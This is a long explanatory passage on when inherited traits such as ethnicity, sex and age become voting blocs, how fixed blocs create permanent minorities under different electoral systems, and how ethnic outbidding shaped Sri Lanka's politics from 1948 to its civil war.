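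Voting in Zambia shifted from linguistic to tribal lines and back, although Zambians' ancestors and mother tongues stayed the same. In later work on ethnic identity, Chandra distinguishes between the traits people inherit, such as skin colour, birthplace or a parent's language, and the categories a society builds from them. Her example is Helen, a fictional woman born in Trinidad who lives in the United States. Helen can call herself black, West Indian or African American, and each label draws on a different selection of her traits. Some of these labels will be of little use to her if the people around her have never heard of Trinidad.

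Inherited traits still limit which categories a person can choose. Many traits are hard to change, and other people can see some of them at a glance, so Helen can't convincingly claim to be German if she has no German ancestors.

Within these limits, the category that politicians emphasise can decide who wins. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's voters speak one language and 40 percent another, and that 55 percent follow one religion and 45 percent another. Suppose also that a quarter of all voters belong to the smaller language group and the larger religion. They will lose an election in which everyone votes by language and win one in which everyone votes by religion. Another 15 percent belong to both minorities and will lose either way, unless someone finds a third category that includes them in a majority.

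Something like this happened in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh around 1990. The Bharatiya Janata Party appealed to Hindus, a large majority there, as a single religious group. A rival party, the Janata Dal, divided that majority by offering reserved government jobs to its lower-ranking castes. Chandra argues that India's constitution makes such moves easier because it leaves open which groups qualify for reserved jobs, so politicians can keep forming new categories.

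### Joking cousins in Mali

In Zambia, one ethnic category can replace another. A tie that cuts across ethnic groups can also weaken the effect of ethnicity, as in Mali. Mali has many ethnic groups, but its parties don't form along ethnic lines, and it ranks low on the index of ethnic voting that Koter reproduces.

In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, Dunning and Harrison (2010) looked for part of the explanation in *cousinage*, or joking kinship, a traditional bond between families with particular surnames. These families treat each other as cousins and exchange ritual insults, commonly accusing each other of eating beans. Many of these bonds link families from different ethnic groups, so a Malian who hears the surname of a stranger from another group may find that they are joking cousins.

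The researchers showed people in Bamako, the capital, a video of a politician giving a speech, and randomly varied the surname they gave him. A Malian surname usually reveals a person's ethnic group and joking cousins, so the same politician could appear to be from a viewer's own ethnic group or another one, and to be the viewer's joking cousin or not.

Viewers rated the politician more highly if he belonged to their own ethnic group, and also if he was a joking cousin. A cousin from another ethnic group was rated about as highly as a non-cousin from the viewer's own group. Ethnicity therefore matters to Malians, but a politician from the wrong group can make up for it with the right surname. The experiment measured opinions of an unfamiliar candidate rather than real votes, so it can't show how much of Mali's party system is due to cousinage.

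### Men and women

Sex seems a more likely basis for a voting bloc than most ethnic traits. Nearly everyone is born with it, others can usually recognise it, and few people change it. Women are also about half the electorate, and for centuries the law gave them good reason to organise against men.

When women gained the vote, some politicians expected them to form a bloc. *Counting Women's Ballots* (Corder and Wolbrecht, 2016) estimates how women in ten US states voted from 1920 onwards, using election returns, census data and statistical methods similar to those Posner used in Zambia. Only about 36 percent of eligible women voted in 1920, compared with 68 percent of men. The women who voted mostly divided between the parties much as the men in their state did.

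The votes of American men and women have since diverged slightly. According to the 2020 national exit poll, 57 percent of women and 45 percent of men voted for Joe Biden, while 42 percent of women and 53 percent of men voted for Donald Trump. On Huber's measure, the electoral distance between men and women in that poll was about 0.12, compared with about 0.46 between black and white voters.

Parties for women have also remained small. One of the most successful was Iceland's Women's Alliance, which won 10 percent of the vote in 1987. Even if all its voters were women, about four in five women who voted must have chosen another party.

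One likely reason is that men and women live together. Simone de Beauvoir argued in *The Second Sex* (1949) that women live dispersed among men, and that home, work and social position tie them more closely to their fathers and husbands than to other women. A married couple usually shares an income, a neighbourhood and children. If a government raises wages in an industry that mostly employs men, many women benefit too. People tend to marry within their ethnic group, however, so a favour to one group often leaves the households of another with nothing.

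If shared households keep men's and women's votes similar, the votes should diverge as marriage declines. Edlund and Pande tested this in *Why Have Women Become Left-Wing?* (2002), using data from the United States. The political gap between men and women was wider in states with more divorce. In surveys that followed the same people over time, women became more likely to support the Democrats after a divorce and less likely after marrying. Edlund and Pande's explanation is that a woman without a husband usually has a lower income and therefore more to gain from redistribution.

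South Korea fits this pattern. In the exit poll for the 2022 presidential election, 59 percent of men under 30 supported the conservative candidate, and 58 percent of women under 30 supported his main opponent. Few South Koreans of that age are married. Among voters over 40, the difference between men and women was small. But marriage may explain only part of the difference among young voters, because young men also have to do military service and young people had argued bitterly about feminism before the election.

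Groups can also be political allies without sharing households. Chewas and Tumbukas were allies in Zambia, even though marriages between them were almost as rare there as in Malawi. In the border villages Posner studied, only 7 percent of the Zambians and 5 percent of the Malawians he interviewed had married someone from the other group. Shared households may prevent a bloc from forming, but they are not necessary to prevent one.

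### Young and old

Nobody can choose their age, but it changes. A young voter who supports higher pensions will pay for them now and collect one later, so he has less reason to treat the old as a rival group. Many people also care about relatives in other generations, including their children's rents and their parents' hospital care.

Even so, age can predict votes well. After Britain's 2019 election, the pollster YouGov estimated that 56 percent of voters aged 18 to 24 had voted Labour and 21 percent Conservative. Among those aged 70 and over, the figures were 14 and 67 percent. The electoral distance between these two age groups is about 0.44, almost the same as between black and white Americans in 2020. However, this comparison leaves out voters aged 25 to 69, and neither party presented itself as the party of one age group.

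Parties that represent one age group tend not to last. In Israel, a pensioners' party called Gil won 7 of the 120 seats in parliament in 2006 and lost all of them in 2009. Votes can therefore follow a trait closely without producing the stable, rival parties of an ethnic census election.

### What turns a trait into a bloc

Sex and age show that a group can be large and easy to recognise without forming its own party. In *Identity and Agency*, a study of Latvia and Bosnia, McClelland (2020) argues that ethnic parties are most likely under two conditions. Ethnicity must separate insiders from outsiders clearly enough for voters to expect benefits from having their group in government, and the electoral system must give the group a realistic chance of winning office if its members vote together.

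A majority often has less to gain from ethnic representation than a minority does, but it can win more easily. McClelland therefore expects ethnic parties to do better among majorities, unless electoral rules help small groups win seats. The theory is about parties that campaign for one group. A minority without such a party can still vote as a bloc, as Huber found among Hindus in Bangladesh.

McClelland also describes a Croat he met in Sarajevo who had grown up during the Bosnian war. He despised ethnic politics and said he wished that Bosnia contained only "normal people", but he planned to vote for the main Croat party. Croats were the smallest of the country's three main groups, the other two were electing their own representatives, and he thought nobody else would look after people like him. This is only one conversation, but it shows how a voter can join an ethnic bloc because he expects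 everyone else to vote by ethnic group.

Combining this argument with the evidence from Africa and from sex and age suggests five conditions that make a trait more likely to become a voting bloc:

1. Others can easily recognise who belongs to the group, and members can't easily leave it. Surnames reveal ethnic origin in Mali. Age is also easy to recognise, but everyone moves from one age group to another.
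2. The group is large enough to influence who holds the office at stake. This condition has the best support, because Posner found the expected pattern both across a border and when Zambia changed its political system.
3. A government can help the group's members without helping everyone else. Patronage makes this easy where groups live in separate households and regions. It is much harder to do for one sex when men and women share their incomes.
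4. Voters have a party that they associate with the group. Kasonde lost most of his Bemba voters when he joined a party that they associated with other groups, and Zambians with no party of their own tended to support the ruling party.
5. Few personal ties cross the line between the groups. The evidence comes from Mali's joking cousins and from research on marriage and divorce, but the Zambian villages show that groups can also be allies when such ties are rare.

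## How fixed voting blocs produce permanent minorities

Once people who share a trait vote as a bloc, their chances of winning an election depend mainly on the size of their group and on how united the other groups are. If there are only two groups and two parties, a short calculation shows how far the smaller group is from power. A minority can govern everyone else when there are more groups or parties.

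### Two groups and two parties

Call the larger group's share of the voters *m*, its cohesion *a* and the smaller group's cohesion *b*. If people in both groups are equally likely to vote, the larger group's party receives this share of the vote:

*ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)

The first part is the support it gets from its own group, and the second is from members of the smaller group who cross over. Horowitz doesn't give this formula, but it follows from the definition of cohesion. It would also apply to humans and digital minds if each group voted as a bloc.

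Suppose the larger group has 60 percent of the voters, and 90 percent of each group votes for its own party. The larger group's party gets 54 percent of the total vote from its own group and 4 percent from the other, or 58 percent in all. The smaller group can't change the outcome by voting unanimously for its own party, because the larger group's party would still have 54 percent. If the smaller group's support for its party stays at 90 percent, that party wins only when the larger group's support for its own party falls below about 77 percent (0.46 ÷ 0.6).

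If both groups have the same cohesion *c*, the larger group's party leads by (2*m* − 1)(2*c* − 1). In the 60–40 country, the lead is 16 points when cohesion is 90 percent and 2 points when it is 55 percent. The larger group's party stays ahead as long as cohesion is above one half.

Turnout and population change matter most when the groups are close in size. In a country divided 52–48, with 90 percent cohesion on both sides, the larger group's party loses if that group's cohesion falls below 87 percent or if slightly more of the party's supporters stay at home. In the 60–40 country, the smaller group would need a turnout rate one and a half times the larger group's to tie.

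### Horowitz's five cases

In 1993, Horowitz described five situations in which free and fair elections exclude much of the population from power. In all of them, each party represents a single ethnic group and few people vote for another group's party.

The simplest case is a fixed majority, in which one group makes up more than half of the electorate and its party wins more than half of the seats. This leaves the other group a permanent minority. Horowitz gives Sri Lanka and Sudan as examples.

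A minority can come to power when a third party splits. Suppose three groups have parties with 40, 40 and 20 percent of the vote. The smallest party divides over which of the others to join, and slightly more than half of it enters government with one of them. Their coalition represents just over 50 percent of voters, but Horowitz expects the larger party to make nearly all the decisions, so a party with 40 percent support rules the rest. He thinks Nigeria and Congo-Brazzaville were roughly in this position after independence. He may underestimate the smaller partner, since a small party that can bring down a government can sometimes demand a lot for staying in it.

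The electoral system can also put a minority in power. Under plurality voting, the majoritarian system used in Britain, a candidate can win a seat with less than half of the vote. If three ethnic groups made up 40, 35 and 25 percent of the voters in every district, and each group voted for its own party, the largest group's party would win every seat. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won three large majorities in Britain with no more than 44 percent of the vote, but their voters could later choose another party. Where each party belongs to an ethnic group, the losers cannot expect to win over the winner's voters. Before Britain changed Guyana's electoral system in the 1960s, a party that mainly represented East Indians won 57 percent of the seats with less than 43 percent of the vote. In Kenya's 1992 election, President Daniel arap Moi's party won 53 percent of the seats with 31 percent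 of the vote, although Moi also relied on intimidation and violence.

In a federation, control of one large state can have a similar effect. Suppose a country has three states, and the largest has as many people as the other two combined. One group makes up two-thirds of the voters in the large state, and therefore a third of the voters in the country. Since this group will always control the state government, smaller groups in the state have little reason to build opposition parties. The dominant group's party can then win all the state's seats, which make up half the national parliament. Nigeria's Northern Region gave a party dominated by the Hausa-Fulani this kind of advantage between 1960 and 1966. The advantage disappeared when Nigeria later divided the region into ten states.

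Horowitz's last case is a coalition in which one group's largest party dominates. The group makes up half the population and divides its vote two to one between two parties, so the larger party gets about 33 percent of all votes. Suppose the remaining voters belong to groups with 30 and 20 percent of the population, and each group splits evenly between two parties. If the 33 percent party forms a government with one party from each of the other groups, the coalition has 58 percent of the vote, and more than half of that comes from the leading party. All three groups have ministers, but policy favours the largest group. Malaysia's ruling coalition worked much like this for decades.

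Horowitz concludes that in such countries "the procedure can be impeccable and the exclusion complete".

### Why proportional representation is not enough

Proportional representation can correct only the part of the problem caused by a mismatch between votes and seats. In Kenya, it would have given Moi's party about 31 percent of the seats, and the party would have needed partners to govern. But where one group has a fixed majority, its party would receive 58 percent of the seats for 58 percent of the vote. Most parliaments can pass laws and choose a government with a bare majority, so the minority could use its 42 percent to speak in debates but not to decide anything.

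Proportional representation would not help in the country divided 40–40–20 either, because the calculation already assumes that seats match votes. Horowitz points out that a country where a minority rules because of the plurality system would face the same difficulty after switching to proportional representation. No group would have a majority, and the parties that formed a coalition could still exclude the others. In the federal example, a proportional vote across the whole country would cut the dominant party's seats from half to about a third, but it might remain the largest party and lead the next government.

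Proportional representation could still help indirectly if it made the blocs less united, and Huber found less ethnic voting in countries that use it. However, the larger group in the 60–40 country would have to become much less united before the smaller one could win. Even if the larger group split between two parties of its own, those parties could govern together.

Horowitz prefers rules that make politicians seek votes from other groups. Nigeria adopted one in 1978, as it prepared to return to civilian government. To win, a presidential candidate must have support spread across two-thirds of the states, which a candidate backed by only one group can't achieve. Indonesia and Kenya later adopted versions of the rule.

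But a group with a secure majority has little reason to accept such limits. Nigerian leaders agreed to them after a civil war, when nobody knew which group would suffer if the fighting resumed. More often, Horowitz argued in 2014, a majority accepts guarantees for minorities only while it is temporarily weak. Of the 78 countries where he found serious ethnic conflict, only about 20 adopted any form of power-sharing between groups, and it lasted more than five years in only nine.

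### Madison and the number of interests

When interest groups are fluid, a majority on one issue can break up on the next. In *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay supporting the proposed United States constitution, James Madison explained why this might protect minorities. He defined a faction as a majority or minority of citizens who share a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or to the good of the community. He worried less about minority factions, because everyone else could outvote them.

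In the same essay, Madison wrote that landowners, manufacturers, merchants, financiers and many smaller groups would inevitably develop different interests. In a small society, one of these interests could easily form a majority and oppress the others. He therefore recommended a larger republic. With more interests in the electorate, a majority would be less likely to share a reason to violate other people's rights, and would find it harder to act together if it did.

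Madison's argument depends on new territory bringing in new interests. If the same two groups lived in the same proportions everywhere, a country could grow tenfold without protecting its minority. Madison was also confident that voters could defeat a minority faction, but this assumes that the other groups can unite against it. In Horowitz's examples of minority rule, the electoral system or divisions among the other groups prevent this.

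### Who loses, and how often

Having many interests also does little good if the same people always end up on the losing side. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, compares electorates in which opinions on different issues line up with those in which they cut across one another. Suppose that there are two issues and that 60 percent of voters are on the winning side of each:

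| Result for the voter | The same people win on both issues | Opinions on the two issues are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on both | 60% | 36% |
| Wins on one | 0% | 48% |
| Loses on both | 40% | 16% |

The average voter wins 60 percent of the time in both columns, but cross-cutting divisions spread the wins more evenly. The difference grows with the number of issues. With five unrelated issues, only about 1 percent of voters would lose on all of them, compared with 40 percent if everyone voted with one of two fixed blocs.

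People who lose on one issue may also be able to trade votes. Take a dairy farmer who wants a milk subsidy, a tenant who wants rent control, and a taxpayer who wants neither. The farmer and the tenant each oppose the other's measure, so both measures would fail in separate votes. But each cares more about getting his own measure than about stopping the other one. They might rank three possible packages as follows:

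| Choice | Farmer | Tenant | Taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Subsidy only | Both measures | Neither measure |
| Second | Both measures | Neither measure | Subsidy only |
| Third | Neither measure | Subsidy only | Both measures |

If the three vote on whether to adopt both measures or neither, the farmer and the tenant pass both. The taxpayer can then propose keeping the subsidy and dropping rent control, which he and the farmer prefer. But the taxpayer and the tenant would rather have neither measure than the subsidy alone, so they can vote the subsidy down, which returns all three to where they started. Voting theorists call this a *cycle*, and in this one a different pair wins each vote and each person loses once.

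Miller proves that nobody can be a permanent loser when majority preferences form a cycle. If a voter lost the vote between every pair of options, the majority's preferences would be the exact reverse of his. His preferences run in order from best to worst, so the majority's would too, and they couldn't form a cycle.

Vote trading can't help the smaller group in an ethnic census election. If the farmer and the taxpayer belonged to the same bloc and ranked all the packages alike, they would win every vote, and the tenant would have nothing to offer either of them. Miller shows that in larger electorates too, if more than half of all voters are on the winning side of both issues, they can defeat any alliance of the others.

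### Whether unstable majorities keep losers loyal

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, pointed out that the cross-cutting divisions that many political scientists had said make democracies stable are largely the same ones that make majority decisions unstable. Theorists of voting had regarded cycles as a defect because they leave no decision secure, but Miller suggested that this instability could be good for democracy. If today's losers can break up the winning majority tomorrow, they have a reason to keep "playing the game".

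The political scientist Adam Przeworski has a similar explanation for why losers accept defeat. Good Authority's article *Why do election losers accept their losses* summarises his view: losers know that there will be another election under the same rules, and they don't know who will win it. A permanent minority can be just as sure that there will be another election, but it already knows that it will lose.

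Miller's claim about cycles is harder to defend. Grofman and Uhlaner, in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, note that researchers almost never observe cycles. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, attributes the expectation of frequent cycles to models in which every possible order of preference is equally likely. This assumption makes cycles as likely as possible, and it is unrealistic because nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity.

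Mackie also doubts that losers would welcome cycles. In the example of the three voters, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the three first choose between both measures and neither, and then compare the winner with the subsidy alone, the farmer gets his favourite package. A different order would give the taxpayer his. Mackie thinks such arbitrary results would anger more people than they reconciled. Miller answered that experienced voters would keep the results close to the political centre. Mackie replies that cycles would then give almost no hope to a minority whose views are far from the centre.

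These objections don't affect Miller's simpler argument about how victories are distributed, which doesn't depend on cycles. Majorities can also change without cycles. Mackie imagines five voters whose opinions are arranged like the five dots on a die. The voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the others, so six majorities are possible, but all of them would choose the same central policy. Parties can also lose power because voters think they have governed badly.

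### When groups need each other's votes

Ethnic voting doesn't always create permanent losers. Mathieu Kérékou, the northern candidate who lost Benin's 1991 runoff, won the presidency in 1996 after a prominent southern leader backed him. The 1991 result had looked like a lasting victory for the south, which was still large enough to win in 1996 but was no longer united.

Horowitz found a more durable system of changing alliances in the Indian state of Kerala. The main groups in its politics are Christians, Muslims, high-caste Hindus called Nairs and lower-caste Hindus called Ezhavas. By the 1960s, it was clear that a government would need support from more than two of these groups. Parties formed two competing coalitions, each with some support from all the main groups, and each coalition agreed before an election who would stand where. A Muslim voter might therefore have to support a Nair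 candidate to help their coalition win, which gave party leaders a reason to avoid offending either group. A group unhappy with one coalition could negotiate with the other, and groups often split between the two. From 1982 to 2016, neither coalition won two state elections in a row.

The groups in Kerala formed coalitions despite serious grievances and fear of one another, but those coalitions depended on some unusual circumstances. The ethnic parties could form them around the Congress party and the Communists, both national parties that claimed to represent no particular group. Also, no group could claim to be the state's original inhabitants, so a group that lost an argument had less reason to reject compromise altogether.

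Malaysia's coalition also began because politicians needed votes from another group. In the 1950s, Malays and non-Malays were about equal in number, and the leading Malay party faced a rival led by a popular Malay politician. The leading party allied with Chinese and Indian parties, and they ran a single list of candidates. Many districts were mixed, so Malay and Chinese candidates needed votes from each other's groups. More extreme parties on both sides attacked the compromises that followed.

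However, the Malay party gradually changed the conditions that had made it compromise. Malay voters outnumbered non-Malay voters, and the party used its greater strength to influence how officials drew the electoral districts. Officials packed Chinese voters into large districts, where their votes elected fewer members of parliament. After ethnic riots in 1969, the government suspended parliament for nearly two years. Malay leaders then brought more parties into the coalition, which reduced the Chinese partners' influence. Non-Malays could still vote, but they had much less effect on national decisions and increasingly supported the opposition. The coalition's Chinese and Indian parties fell from 40 seats in 2004 to 11 in 2013.

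The Malay party's dominance did not last either. A new alliance of Chinese, Malay and multiethnic parties won several states in 2008. In 2013 it received more votes than the government but fewer seats, because of how the districts were drawn. The governing coalition finally lost a national election in 2018, and the opposition leader Anwar Ibrahim became prime minister in 2022 with support from the Malay party he had spent years opposing. Under the original coalition, the Malay majority had stopped needing minority votes, but divisions among Malays later made those votes valuable again.

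A government can exclude some groups even when no group has a majority. According to Horowitz, none of Zambia's main groups made up more than a fifth of the population, and both Kaunda's party and the MMD, which defeated it in 1991, came to power with support from many of them. After each victory, the groups fought over positions, and those that lost left the ruling party. Horowitz thinks such broad alliances have too many supporters to reward once they have defeated their common opponent. Kaunda protected his shrinking following by banning other parties, and in 1993 Horowitz expected the MMD to follow the same course. Instead, Zambians voted out the MMD in 2011 and its successor in 2021.

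Voting blocs can also dissolve when society changes. Before the Second World War, most people in the Netherlands and Austria belonged to separate religious or class communities, each with its own party and associations. As religion declined after the war and more people took office jobs in cities, voters began to move between parties. Horowitz doubts that such changes will help Belgium or Bosnia, because people can leave a church or a social class more easily than a group they were born into.

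## Sri Lanka and competition for the majority's vote

Politicians from a secure majority can ignore a minority's votes, but that alone doesn't explain why they would compete to treat the minority worse. The political scientists Rabushka and Shepsle explained this competition through *outbidding* in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972). When two parties depend on the same group's votes, each can gain by taking a harder line than its rival against another group. A party that favours compromise risks being accused of betraying its own people.

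One of their main examples was Ceylon, which became Sri Lanka the year their book came out. About 70 percent of its people were Sinhalese, mostly Buddhists who spoke Sinhala. Ceylon Tamils, whose ancestors had come from India many centuries earlier, made up 11 percent and lived mainly in the north and east. Another 12 percent were Indian Tamils, whose families had come in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to work on tea estates. Moors, who are Muslims, made up 6 percent.

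### How outbidding works

Rabushka and Shepsle assume that members of an ethnic group agree on what they want, that the groups want opposite things, and that everyone sees the conflict in the same terms. They also assume that people feel so strongly about ethnic issues that they would rather gamble on getting everything than be sure of getting half.

In an example with invented numbers, let 0 stand for equal status for Sinhala and Tamil, and 1 for Sinhala as the only official language. A Sinhalese voter with intense views might value a policy at the square of its position, so a compromise at 0.5 is worth only 0.25 to him. A vague party slogan that he thinks is equally likely to lead to either extreme is worth 0.5. If Tamil voters value policies in the same way from the other end of the scale, they also prefer the slogan to the compromise, and a party with support from both groups can hold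 together for a while. But a rival that commits to Sinhala alone offers Sinhalese voters a policy worth 1, so the vague party loses them.

This last step would work even if voters disliked risk, because anyone who wants Sinhala alone will prefer a firm promise of it to a vague one. But it requires Sinhalese voters to agree and to care about language more than anything else. Otherwise a moderate party could combine the Tamil votes with some Sinhalese ones. In a country divided 70–30, a party with every minority vote needs only about 29 percent of the majority's votes to win.

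Ceylon's electoral map made such a combination hard to form. Most constituencies elected one member by plurality. Over 95 percent of people in Jaffna, in the far north, were Tamil, while Sinhalese made up at least 80 percent of the population in much of the west and south. A Sinhalese politician who made concessions to Tamils could lose votes in his own constituency, and the Tamils who benefited voted elsewhere.

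### The citizenship laws of 1948 and 1949

Indian Tamils were the exception, because many of them lived among Sinhalese in the central hills. In the 1947 election, a year before independence, they won seven seats in parliament and helped left-wing candidates in several others. The Citizenship Act of 1948 then set conditions that most estate labourers couldn't meet. In 1949, Parliament relaxed the conditions somewhat, but most still didn't qualify. That year Parliament also limited the vote to citizens. Around 700,000 people were left stateless.

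Rabushka and Shepsle reproduce figures that compare the seats each group won with its share of the population:

| | Sinhalese | Ceylon Tamils | Indian Tamils | Moors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats due by population, 1947–56 | 66 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Won in 1947 | 69 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Won in 1952 | 74 | 13 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Seats due by population, 1960–65 | 106 | 17 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
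| Won in 1965 | 121 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

Most of the lost seats went to Sinhalese members. Estate workers still counted towards the number of seats their area received, so the voters there, who were mostly Sinhalese, elected additional members. By 1965, Sinhalese politicians held 80 percent of the seats.

Outbidding doesn't explain these laws very well. The United National Party (UNP), which governed after independence, passed them before it had a serious Sinhalese nationalist rival. Its strongest opponents were Marxist parties, and many Indian Tamils supported the left, so the UNP had a partisan reason to remove Indian Tamils from the electorate.

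The laws also divided the Ceylon Tamils. The leader of their main party, the Tamil Congress, had joined the UNP government. S. J. V. Chelvanayakam left the party in protest and in 1949 helped found the Federal Party, which campaigned for Tamil self-government within a federation. In 1964, India and Ceylon agreed to divide most of the stateless people between the two countries, but the last of these people had to wait until 2003 for a law that gave them citizenship.

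### The "Sinhala Only" election of 1956

Under British rule, government jobs required English. Christian missionaries had opened a disproportionate number of their schools in the Tamil north, and Tamils held about 30 percent of posts in the bureaucracy, although there were six Sinhalese for every Ceylon Tamil. Most people knew no English, and a movement to replace it took the slogan *swabhasha*, or "our own language". Sinhalese could take this to mean Sinhala, while Tamils could take it to mean both Sinhala and Tamil. Rabushka and Shepsle treat the slogan as a real example of the vague position in their model.

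The Sinhalese also had reasons to feel threatened. Only five or six million people in the world spoke their language, all of them in Ceylon, while 40 to 50 million spoke Tamil, most of them across a narrow strait in southern India. Supporters of making Sinhala the only official language argued that Tamils were a minority only on the island.

S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike, a minister from the United National Party (UNP), left the government in 1951 and founded the Sri Lanka Freedom Party (SLFP). At first, both parties wanted both Sinhala and Tamil to be official languages. As the 1956 election approached, Bandaranaike called for Sinhala to be the only official language, and the UNP followed. Bandaranaike promised to make the change within 48 hours of taking office, while the UNP said it would need two or three years. The UNP also told Tamils that they could go on using their language in the north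 and east, which helped Bandaranaike argue that it wasn't sincere about adopting Sinhala alone.

Bandaranaike's coalition won 51 of the 95 seats with about 40 percent of the vote. The UNP won 28 percent and kept only eight seats. The new cabinet had no Tamil members, and parliament quickly made Sinhala the only official language. The government had planned to provide for the "reasonable use of Tamil" but dropped the idea under pressure from its hardliners. From then until Rabushka and Shepsle wrote, no Tamil constituency elected a candidate from a party that wasn't exclusively Tamil.

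The election fits the theory closely, with one exception. The Lanka Sama Samaja Party (LSSP), the largest of the Marxist parties, defended equal status for both languages and still won 14 seats, nearly all in Sinhalese areas. Sinhalese voters were therefore less united on language than the model assumes, or some cared more about other things. Bandaranaike had also agreed not to compete with the Marxists in many constituencies, which helped his coalition defeat the UNP without winning most Sinhalese votes.

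### The failure of two compromises

When the Federal Party threatened a campaign of non-violent protest, Bandaranaike negotiated. In July 1957, he and Chelvanayakam agreed that Tamil would be the language of a national minority and that the government would use it for administration in the north and east. Regional councils would take over some powers, including control over settling farmers on new land. The Federal Party called off its campaign.

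The UNP, which had lost an election partly because voters thought it too soft on Tamils, now attacked Bandaranaike for the same fault. J. R. Jayewardene, one of its leaders, led a protest march towards Kandy. In April 1958, Buddhist monks, many of whom had campaigned for Bandaranaike, gathered outside his home and refused to leave until he renounced the pact, which he did the same day. In May, mobs in the south beat Tamils and burned their homes and shops, Tamils in the north retaliated against Sinhalese, and hundreds of people died.

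Later that year, Parliament passed a law allowing some official use of Tamil, but extremist pressure delayed its implementing regulations for another seven years. A Buddhist monk shot Bandaranaike in 1959. Rabushka and Shepsle think the law was probably the reason, though the monk accused of planning the murder had also quarrelled with the government over business contracts.

In March 1960, the UNP won 50 seats and the SLFP 46 in a parliament that now had 151 elected members. The Federal Party could have helped either of them govern, but neither could accept the Federal Party's demands without losing its own hardliners. At a second election in July, the SLFP won 75 seats under Bandaranaike's widow, Sirimavo, who promised to finish the change to Sinhala.

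The parties exchanged roles in 1965, when the UNP won 66 seats and formed a government with help from the Federal Party. The government included the country's first Tamil minister since 1956. It issued the long-delayed regulations on the use of Tamil, and its prime minister, Dudley Senanayake, promised Chelvanayakam district councils. This time the SLFP led the protests against concessions, joined by the LSSP, which had given up its support for equal status. Senanayake abandoned the councils in 1968, and the Federal Party left the government.

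These two episodes are the best evidence for outbidding in Sri Lanka. Each main party made an agreement with Tamil leaders while in government and opposed a similar one while out of power. That pattern can be explained by competition for Sinhalese votes, but not by a lasting difference in the parties' attitudes to Tamils.

Rabushka and Shepsle recognise that the ethnic issue didn't dominate every election. In 1965, the main topics were economic mismanagement and Mrs Bandaranaike's allegedly dictatorial methods. Their claim that ethnic appeals returned her to power in 1970 is less convincing. The SLFP won 90 seats and the UNP 17, but the UNP received slightly more votes. The SLFP and its Marxist allies had again avoided competing with each other and had promised voters more subsidised rice.

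### From the 1972 constitution to the vote for a separate state

The SLFP and its allies had the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution on their own. The constitution of 1972 gave Buddhism the "foremost place" among the country's religions and protected Sinhala's status as the official language from change by ordinary law. It also dropped a section of the previous constitution that forbade parliament to discriminate against a community or religion. The minister responsible for drafting it, Colvin R. de Silva of the LSSP, had warned in 1956 that a country with one official language would become two nations.

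Changes to university admissions affected fewer people but caused at least as much anger in Jaffna, where families had long relied on education to enter government service and the professions. In 1971, the government began to require higher marks from students who sat their examinations in Tamil. To study medicine, a Tamil-medium applicant needed 250 marks out of 400, while a Sinhala-medium applicant needed 229. The government added district quotas in 1974. The Tamil share of places in science-based courses fell from about a third in 1970 to about a fifth in the mid-1970s.

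The district quotas helped applicants from poor rural districts, including some Tamil ones, and hurt applicants from Colombo as well as Jaffna, so they did not divide people neatly by ethnic group. But they came after a rule that openly distinguished students by language, and many Tamils in Jaffna saw both as parts of the same policy.

In 1976, the Federal Party and other Tamil groups formed the Tamil United Liberation Front (TULF) and called for an independent state, Tamil Eelam. The TULF asked Tamils to treat the 1977 election as a vote on independence. It won 18 of the 168 seats with just over 6 percent of the national vote. It took all 14 seats in the Northern Province but only four in the more mixed Eastern Province, so its claim to speak for Tamils was much stronger in the north of its proposed state than in the east.

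Among the Sinhalese, the 1977 election was mostly about shortages, unemployment and Mrs Bandaranaike's decision to extend her term. Rabushka and Shepsle had written in 1972 that the economy would probably decide the next election, which would help the UNP. The UNP, which acknowledged Tamil grievances in its campaign, won 140 seats, and the SLFP fell to eight. The TULF, a separatist party, therefore became the official opposition to a government that didn't need its votes. Within weeks, rumours of Tamil violence against Sinhalese set off new riots in which more than a hundred people died, most of them Tamils.

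### The pogrom of 1983 and the civil war

By this time, several small groups of young Tamils had taken up arms. One of them, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, began by killing policemen and Tamils it regarded as collaborators. The government responded in 1979 with a Prevention of Terrorism Act that let the police hold suspects for up to 18 months without trial. In 1981, policemen and others burned down the public library in Jaffna, which held nearly 100,000 books and manuscripts. Horowitz warns that when excluded groups turn to unlawful protest, governments tend to pass laws that allow arbitrary arrest and restrict free speech.

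On 23 July 1983, the Tigers killed 13 soldiers near Jaffna. For about a week, mobs in Colombo and other towns murdered Tamils and burned their homes and businesses. Some attackers carried electoral registers, which showed where Tamils lived. Police and soldiers often stood by, and some took part. Prisoners at Colombo's main jail killed 53 Tamil inmates. The government counted fewer than 400 dead in the whole pogrom, while other estimates go as high as 3,000.

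In August, parliament required its members to swear that they would not support a separate state. The TULF's members refused and lost their seats, so most Tamils in the north no longer had representatives in parliament. Thousands of young Tamils joined the armed groups, and India trained and armed many of them. The war lasted until the army defeated the Tigers in May 2009.

The United Nations has estimated that 80,000 to 100,000 people died in the war. The number of civilians killed in its last months is much more uncertain. UN staff in Sri Lanka counted 7,721 deaths between August 2008 and 13 May 2009, but they could not reach most of the fighting and stopped counting before the final days. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians could have died, and an internal UN review the next year cited credible information that over 70,000 people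 were unaccounted for. During the fighting, the government claimed it was causing no civilian casualties.

### How much competition for votes explains

Sinhalese and Tamils were divided politically long before parties competed for power in an independent state. British rule had produced the unequal access to English schooling and brought in the estate workers. The Ceylon National Congress, which united Sinhalese and Tamil leaders in 1919, split two years later over how to divide seats in the colonial legislature. Tamil leaders later proposed reserving half the seats for minorities. A British commission that arrived in 1944 rejected this and relied on constitutional safeguards and the good will of the politician it expected to become the first prime minister.

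This history explains why language and government jobs were sensitive subjects, but competition for Sinhalese votes explains why both main parties abandoned equal status for Tamil within a few months of each other, and why neither could carry out the agreements of 1957 and 1965. These failures discredited Tamil leaders who had worked through parliament. Chelvanayakam had asked for federalism for over 20 years before he took up the demand for independence.

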